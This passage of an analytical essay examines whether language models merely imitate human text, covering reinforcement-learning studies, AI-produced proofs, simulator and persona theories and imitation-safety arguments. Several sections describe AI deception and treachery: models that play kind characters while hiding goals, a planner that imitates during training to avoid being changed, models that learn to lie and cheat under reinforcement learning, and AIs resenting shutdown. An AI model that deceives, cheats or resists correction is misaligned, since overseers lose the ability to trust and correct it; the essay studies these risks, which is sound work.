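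Even if much of a model's reasoning ability came from pretraining, that would not mean the model copied it from people. Base models learned to add with dials during pretraining, although people don't write out sums that way. Byrnes's answer about "blah" concerns what the model outputs and doesn't explain how the network computes it.

Byrnes also argues that post-training changes a model's parameters much less than pretraining does. He believes that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses most of its computation to generate attempts and relatively little to update the model. That may well be true, but a small change in parameters can greatly affect what a model can do. In his example, the two later stages cut the average number of attempts needed from a thousand to about three. He accepts that his rule might stop being true if developers scaled up this kind of training enough.

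### Habits that the reward can build on

If reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model already does, it should improve only models that already do something useful. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

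Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already did four things more often than Llama: checking its results, going back after a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Skilled human problem solvers do these things too. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on sample solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as Qwen, this version of Llama did at least as well.

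Llama did equally well when all the sample solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. It stayed at about 30% to 35% when the samples contained an empty chain of thought or filler of the same length. The improvement therefore came from the habits, not from correct examples or extra tokens.

When the samples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced the use of subgoals and working backwards, because the reward favored the habits that were useful for this game.

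Gandhi and colleagues also changed the pretraining text. They found that checking and backtracking are uncommon even in OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that showed these habits and pages that mostly didn't, and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both sets in the same format. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

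This is strong evidence for the imitation view, because a difference in the training text determined how much the model could gain from the reward. The link to human writing is somewhat indirect, since a model had rewritten the pages. Countdown also suits these habits unusually well, because a player can easily try a combination, see that it misses the target and go back.

### What base models can do with many attempts

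If a base model can already solve a problem occasionally, it should succeed when it gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

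Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them.

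They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. To support this, they show that the base model gave the trained model's solutions probabilities typical of its own more likely solutions. This is weaker evidence, partly because it covers only two contest problems. It also relies on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and an average can hide a single decisive token. If the base model gives the decisive token in a thousand-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

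In the same study, models did gain new abilities from distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model scored higher than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Copying another model's solutions therefore extended what a model could do, which reinforcement learning had failed to do.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, at 13 points during its reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them. The probes worked about equally well throughout training. Another probe could distinguish early versions of the model from late ones at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training makes the model give its best reasoning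 first without changing the reasoning itself. However, the model's first-attempt score on school problems rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain.

### Problems that were out of reach

A fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem that a model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise the score, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, so it may no longer solve some other problems. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first-attempt score on two harder tests barely changed over three quarters of the training, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

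The researchers then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the total number of solvable problems still fell because the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

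Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain that way. They trained the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these problems, but they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1. The training could only make the failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for approaches the model had rarely tried.

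Their finished method, which mostly skips problems the model can already solve, produced modest gains. On the 2025 AIME, an American school math contest, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other tests it stayed within half a point of the base model's score. They also found that some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short training run comes from the model learning to put its answers in the expected format.

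*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a much larger effect in a longer run, using problems that the base model never solved, even with many attempts. The researchers first gave the model partial credit for each test its solution passed, so it could learn from partly correct attempts. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then jumped, and the trained model ended up solving nearly all the problems. In such a case, reinforcement learning supplies far more bits than in Byrnes's example.

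A jump like this need not involve any new kind of step. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works this way, improving the model's performance on sub-tasks that the base model can already do and combining them into solutions it never produced.

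Results on the arithmetic game Countdown provide some evidence that models can recombine steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than the training problems had, and problems whose solution trees had shapes not seen in training. They learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still had difficulty with some of the lopsided ones.

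Recombination doesn't always work, though. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved the mathematical skills that a model practised, but did not help with problems that combined greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. In most settings that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model is already reasonably likely to give good answers.

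Evidence from inside networks is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. Other features were already present in the base model and became stronger. Bangera and Gupta found a clear internal change at the final answer but almost none at the reasoning steps, though they studied a different model and used probes.

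*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of this research, describes a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how hard a problem is for the base model. Reinforcement learning selects among existing solutions where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of that model's ability. Most results from open models fit this view, but many of those models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to much larger models trained for much longer.

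### Reasoning without worked examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to train a reasoning model without giving it examples of reasoning in post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released it in January 2025, trained a large base model directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. The model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its chains of thought grew much longer and began to include re-examination of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches.

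The model may have learned these habits from human text rather than inventing them. Its base model's training text included mathematics written by people, and Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found similar self-checking in base models before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero shows that post-training can work without worked examples, but its pretraining text still contained them.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. This was possible because every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produces a reward to learn from. If an untrained language model attempted a proof, it would write gibberish, and a proof checker would reject every attempt. Pretraining on human text makes the model right often enough to learn from the rewards.

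A reward for correct answers does not keep the reasoning close to ordinary writing. The chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1-Zero were often hard to read and mixed languages. For the companion model R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and later added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy.

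Gandhi and colleagues saw a milder change in Qwen as it learned Countdown. At first it wrote its checks in words, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the ones that failed.

Such changes make a chain of thought less like published human writing, but not always less like human thinking. A practised Countdown player would probably stop explaining each failed attempt too, and bilingual people often switch languages in the middle of a thought. A private code would be stronger evidence that a model no longer followed human reasoning steps. Anthropic's paraphrasing test found no sign of one, but it covered only mathematics problems, and longer training gives the text more chance to drift.

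### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. A model that starts by learning from human text can therefore go beyond what the people who wrote it could do, which settles one part of the original dispute. It is much harder to establish whether the model uses human techniques to do so.

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for one like it for decades. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's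 GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the work. Specialists must therefore be able to follow the ideas, though they might not have thought of them.

Three days earlier, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the next day independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that all the steps were valid.

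Nobody can yet say whether this proof recombines known techniques. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

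The Lean code is little help here, because each line has to follow from accepted rules no matter who or what wrote it, and the finished proof need not show how Claude found it. A second proof might be more useful. A commenter under Aaronson's post linked to an announcement that a person might have proved the hypothesis months earlier, with a proof about a fiftieth as long. If that proof is correct, mathematicians could check whether the two share their main ideas.

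Another result from the same month contradicted what many experts believed. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, with ω = 3 for the school method. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible value of ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2. A model that only repeated expert opinion would probably have produced the answer 2. But mathematicians also sometimes prove things their colleagues thought were false, so the surprising answer does not show that the method was unfamiliar to them.

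Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, has commented more directly on a model's ideas. She had spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of it among 372 mathematical results. The next day, her husband, Aaronson, published her messages to him about it on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and described it as "some alien craziness". The code differed from the long code and the short code, which researchers in the field already knew. She still thought there might be a proof that used a third, more natural code.

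This was Moshkovitz's first impression, on the day the proof came out. She also found the paper horribly written, so some of the strangeness may come from the presentation. The proof draws on earlier human work, although she complained that many of the citations were irrelevant. Still, she knows the standard techniques for this problem, and the central construction was not one of them. Her comments are the best evidence so far that a model's mathematical ideas can differ from those specialists would try.

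The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which AlphaGo Zero did not, and then improved by playing against itself. It estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a person would play Move 37, but its search rated the move highly, so AlphaGo played it and went on to win the game. By the measure used for Byrnes's example, choosing that move took only about 13 bits of selection. A system that chooses among possibilities it learned from people can therefore find one that almost no person would choose.

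## Whether a trained predictor has goals or a character of its own

AlphaGo played Move 37 because its search rated the move highly, so it makes sense to say the program was trying to win. It is less clear whether a language model is trying to do anything. Calling it a predictor doesn't help much, because people use the word to make three different claims.

Gradient descent selects every base model for predicting text well, and the model computes probabilities for the next token from the text it is given. It doesn't follow that the model wants its predictions to be good and would act to improve them if it could. A pocket calculator doesn't want its sums to come out right, even though it computes sums and its makers rejected designs that got them wrong.

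### What pretraining rewards

A model with the goal of lowering its loss might steer a text towards something easy to predict, such as a list of numbers. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why pretraining never rewards this. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change it. The training program scores the model's probabilities against the token the author wrote, then moves on to the author's next token whatever the model predicted.

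Suppose half the pages headed "Today's exercise" continue with the whole numbers in order, which the model predicts perfectly. The other half continue with a poem, and the model's total loss on the poem's words is 3.0. The model first has to predict which of the two will follow. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69 for that choice and 1.5 for the rest of the page, for a total of 2.19. If it gives the whole numbers a probability of 0.9, the loss for the choice rises to 1.20. The loss for the rest stays at 1.5, because half the pages still contain poems, so the total is 2.70. Gradient descent therefore pushes the probability back towards 0.5.

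Pretraining never scores text that the model has sampled itself. If it did, a model that chose numbers 90% of the time would have to predict a poem only 10% of the time, and its later loss would fall from 1.5 to 0.3. Pretraining also gives a base model no direct incentive to avoid repetitive loops in the text it generates, because that text is never scored.

A network could still accidentally develop a goal of controlling its text, because training incentives don't determine everything it learns. But the pretraining objective gives no reason to expect such a goal.

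### Work done for later tokens

Although a model gains nothing in pretraining by choosing easy words, it does gain by preparing for words that come later. Because attention heads carry values forward through the text, the values h at position s affect the loss there and at every later position:

∂L/∂hₛ = Σ ∂ℓₜ/∂hₛ

Here ℓₜ is the loss on the prediction made at position t, and the sum runs over every t from s onwards. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the computation at each position partly to improve later predictions. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely to be "is", which the network can predict without the tower's location. It starts retrieving the location anyway, because a later word may depend on it. Claude similarly chooses a rhyme before it writes the line.

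Preparing for later words can make the next prediction slightly worse, since a network has limited capacity. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, that blocked such preparation. Researchers trained four ordinary networks and four in which the loss at later positions could not adjust earlier computations. The restriction did almost no harm to performance at 117 million parameters, but the harm grew with network size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The post suggests that larger networks rely more on preparation, though it gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

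Pretraining does not teach a model to leave notes in its output for later use. A commenter under the post shows this with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Suppose a model has to write the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh, which is hard for it to compute. It could write 55.0000000000034, storing the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, and then add 34 to 55 to get 89. But the training text contains a plain 55, so the extra digits would only raise the loss, and the model would receive 55 as its next input whatever it had predicted.

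Reinforcement learning does reward such notes, including an ordinary chain of thought, because the reward depends on what follows from the model's own tokens. Unlike a base model, a model trained this way has learned to write some tokens because of their consequences.

Text written by models also ends up on the web and in later models' pretraining data. Within one training run, that text is as fixed as any other, so a model still can't make its own task easier. Over several generations, though, one model's habits affect what its successors learn to predict, and the post leaves open what this does to them.

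The author also reports that larger models often write as if they had noticed that a model was producing the text. A sceptical commenter asked for a reproducible example from a base model. Other users replied that they had seen the same thing but gave no example. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text and base models cannot. If so, most of this ability comes from training a model to be an assistant.

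### Simulators and characters

A base model can write convincing dialogue for a person with goals. In Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), a researcher writing as janus proposed distinguishing the model from the person. Janus calls a model trained to predict a simulator and compares it to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops. The people and things in its text are simulacra, comparable to the objects that obey those laws.

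For example, a model might continue a story about a smuggler who has to get radioactive material across several borders. The smuggler works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. But the model would write his arrest just as readily if the story seemed to be heading that way, so the wish to cross the borders is the smuggler's, not the model's. The essay generalises this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", the idea that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the model's own.

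Yudkowsky rejected this description in the last line of his 2023 post, where he wrote that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. He objected to the idea that a network mostly becomes the thing it predicts, with a small extra part that works out which thing to become. Someone predicting how a flint handaxe will chip reasons about the handaxe from outside, without behaving like one inside, and a network might reason about the smuggler in the same way.

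*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* also says that language models are predictors rather than simulators, and that a system can predict very well and still be bad at generating plausible text. The answer sheets discussed earlier show another problem with calling these models simulators, since a model that is still uncertain whether the author is careful or careless is not simulating either one.

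Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment, accepted that models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation forward one moment at a time. He still defended the essay, because people need a word that distinguishes the character from the network. The helpful assistant that users meet as ChatGPT or Claude is a simulacrum, and its stated wishes are not automatically the network's. That distinction doesn't depend on how the network produces the character.

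### The sober actress

If the character and the network are separate, a network might play a kind character while having quite different goals. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for this possibility in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They return to Yudkowsky's actress and imagine her predicting each drunk in a bar individually. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she has to stay sober, because otherwise she might confuse what one drunk would say with what another would.

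Now suppose someone keeps adjusting the actress's brain to improve her predictions, as gradient descent adjusts a network. An adjustment that made her drunk would make her predictions worse, so the process would not keep it.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to anger. People can predict what an angry friend will do by feeling a little of the anger themselves, which works because human brains share the same basic structure. A network starts out unlike any person, so it can't use this method, and they expect it to learn another one. They conclude that angry or kind words from a model are very weak evidence that the model is angry or kind.

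Drunkenness is a convenient example for them because it obviously interferes with prediction, but it is less obvious that kindness would. Davis raises this problem in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that a network trained to predict the answers to clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, really does learn to do it, and asks why a network trained on the behaviour of kind people shouldn't learn to be kind.

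Doomimir answers that arithmetic consists only of knowledge, whereas knowing what a kind person would say is different from being kind. Simplicia replies that people only need the AI to behave kindly, much as an image generator can do a commissioned artist's job without working like an artist inside. She also denies that there is an actress, arguing that the language model is itself the model of people, not an agent that has one and uses it for its own purposes.

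Doomimir replies that this is true only for now. He expects more powerful systems to search for ways of reaching goals, and sees no reason why their model of a kind person should control that search, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't control your brain. When Simplicia says that the difference should show up somewhere in behaviour, he compares the AI to a con man who repays a $5 loan so that you will lend him more.

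Simplicia has the better argument about base models. The analogy depends on the network having wishes of its own, as an actress does offstage, and that is the point in dispute. The chess network Maia-2 resembles the actress in that it detects better moves than the ones it predicts, but nothing in that experiment suggests that it wants to play them. Doomimir's point about search is stronger for models after reinforcement learning, because they have been rewarded for reaching results.

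### Habits without a wish to imitate

Steven Byrnes is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about future AI, but he gives a very different account of today's models. *Foom & Doom 2* starts from a difference between models and people. A person's brain predicts sounds when she listens to someone, and sends commands to her larynx when she speaks. Her predictions don't automatically turn into speech, so she copies other people only when some part of her wants to. She may take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

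A language model can imitate text without wanting to. If pretraining teaches it that the letter "a" comes next in some context, sampling makes it write "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. He thinks the model also acquires human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because these underlie the behaviour in people. People who write kindly are rarely preparing to betray the reader, so a model that has learned to write kindly probably isn't either.

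Byrnes expects later training to gradually remove this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a base model's behaviour is kindness that would last, 1% is kindness that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and 39% is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes most of the 39% but leaves the other two in a ratio of 60 to 1, because raters can't tell them apart. Training that rewards completed tasks then favours whatever works, including deception, so the share of treacherous behaviour grows. Byrnes offers this as a simplified sketch, and supports the last step with a general argument about agents that pursue goals and with users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

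In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, he extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He says that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals, and that only imitation brings human restraint with it. He thinks only search can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so developers will eventually build systems that rely on it. He cites Yudkowsky's 2023 post as a more pessimistic view of imitation, which he doesn't accept.

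A commenter asked why a model couldn't imitate the way people make discoveries, including their social instincts. In reply, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argued that to keep making progress, the models would have to select which new ideas to keep based on what succeeds, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries.

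The proofs of 2026 make this worry more immediate. If reinforcement learning took models beyond the mathematicians they learned from, Byrnes's account implies that the same training also made them more willing to cheat. Researchers could test this by giving tasks that reward cheating to versions of one model saved at successive points in its reinforcement learning. If he is right, the later versions will cheat more, even on tasks they can solve honestly.

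### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a model's character comes from its pretraining text, changing the text should change the character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% new documents, written by other models, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

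The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The new documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503. The models chose the bad action this often:

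| Pretraining text | Situations covered by new documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they helped even in situations the new documents did not cover. All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Oddly, after post-training, the model trained with bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

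This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model behaves as an assistant, as Byrnes and janus would both expect, but much weaker evidence about motives. A base model answering these questions is predicting what an AI assistant would do, and the new documents changed its training text about AI assistants. An actress given a different script would also change her performance. Yudkowsky and Soares made this objection in advance about an imagined AI trained only on people's kind words, saying that it might move them to tears but would still be a performance.

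The experiment also has practical limits. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the stage that Byrnes expects to cause the damage.

### The Assistant and the network behind it

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on the idea of characters to explain post-trained models. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

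This explains a result from 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more plausible. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the effect largely went away, because writing it no longer implied malice.

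Studies of networks' internals provide some support. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another group found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion in a text as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones. This shows that the representation came from pretraining, but a network can represent an emotion without having it.

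Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant explains everything a post-trained model does. In their most telling experiment, a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude a task it prefers, such as a probability problem about dice, if it lands heads, or a harmful task if it lands tails. The text stops mid-turn, just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions it usually favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model stayed around 50%.

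A network whose only goal was to predict well would give each side of a fair coin a 50% chance, because the outcome doesn't depend on which task Claude prefers. The result therefore counts against the third meaning of "predictor" for this model, and against the idea that post-training changes only the Assistant's lines. It doesn't show where the preference is. Marks and colleagues consider it possible that the network itself has acquired the preference, that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text, or that the network has learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

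When researchers test a language model outside a conversation, they usually find no sign of a hidden purpose. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it treated the words as part of a programmer's file and continued the file, much as a base model might.

Even if the system has no hidden purpose, the Assistant's character might not be enough to predict what the whole system does. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Users would be deceived in both cases, but in the second no character is lying,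 so testing each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

### Whether imitators are safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that uncertainty about a network's insides matters less if it is only imitating people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they point out, and very few would let humanity die out if they had that control. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating people very badly, whereas an advanced imitator should do it well.

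Cohen and Hutter then answer several arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that a network that predicts people making plans must contain something that can plan, and that this part might discover that it could best achieve its ends by controlling humans. They reply that a planning routine needs to be given a goal and a list of possible actions, and then only returns a plan. For example, to predict a manager who is setting up a computer factory, the network might work out which emails she would send. No computers get built unless something sends those emails, and the network doesn't need to send them to predict her.

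Another argument is that a network might contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a network would still need a part that does the imitating. The planner's only useful job during training would be to approve that part's output, and "a rock could do that", so gradient descent should repurpose the planner's parameters. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

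Their case is fairly convincing for base models, at least when a text begins the way human texts do. It depends partly on the fact that no single person could take over the world, which is less reassuring if someone runs a million fast copies of an imitator together. It also has little bearing on models after heavy reinforcement learning. No mathematician had managed to produce the proofs of 2026, so a model that can produce them no longer closely imitates a person.

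*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes this point against the persona account. It accepts that Claude now behaves roughly as a decent person would. For example, a friendly Claude controlling a robot would not kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine, and plenty of human text is relevant to such choices. But no text describes how a real superintelligence behaved, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is nothing like the way people grow up. The post therefore predicts that Claude's values will develop differently from the way human values would. One commenter replied that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expected the motives that training had already reinforced to persist as the model improved.

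Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, questioned in a December 2025 talk whether an AI's motives need to be human-like. He finds it plausible that today's methods produce strange motives, but says this only means an AI will behave strangely in some situations. To predict disaster, one must also show that it will behave strangely in the situations that matter, and catastrophically. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, such as labeling a subtly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, but they still work well on most new pictures.

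The danger of giving an AI slightly wrong values depends on what people want the AI for. Carlsmith agrees that it would be reckless to give such an AI unlimited power, but he would say the same of a human. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions outright, such as resisting shutdown. Similarly, an honest person won't tell a lie even to prevent five later ones, and her idea of honesty can differ a little from other people's without making her dangerous. He concedes that an AI searching hard for ways to reach a distant goal might find a way around such rules, and that one hiding its intentions would defeat most tests.

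He also doubts that human-like motives would be reassuring in themselves. People in an AI's position would work constantly while others studied them, altered their minds and could switch them off. Many would resent this, and a model that had learned its character from people might respond the same way.
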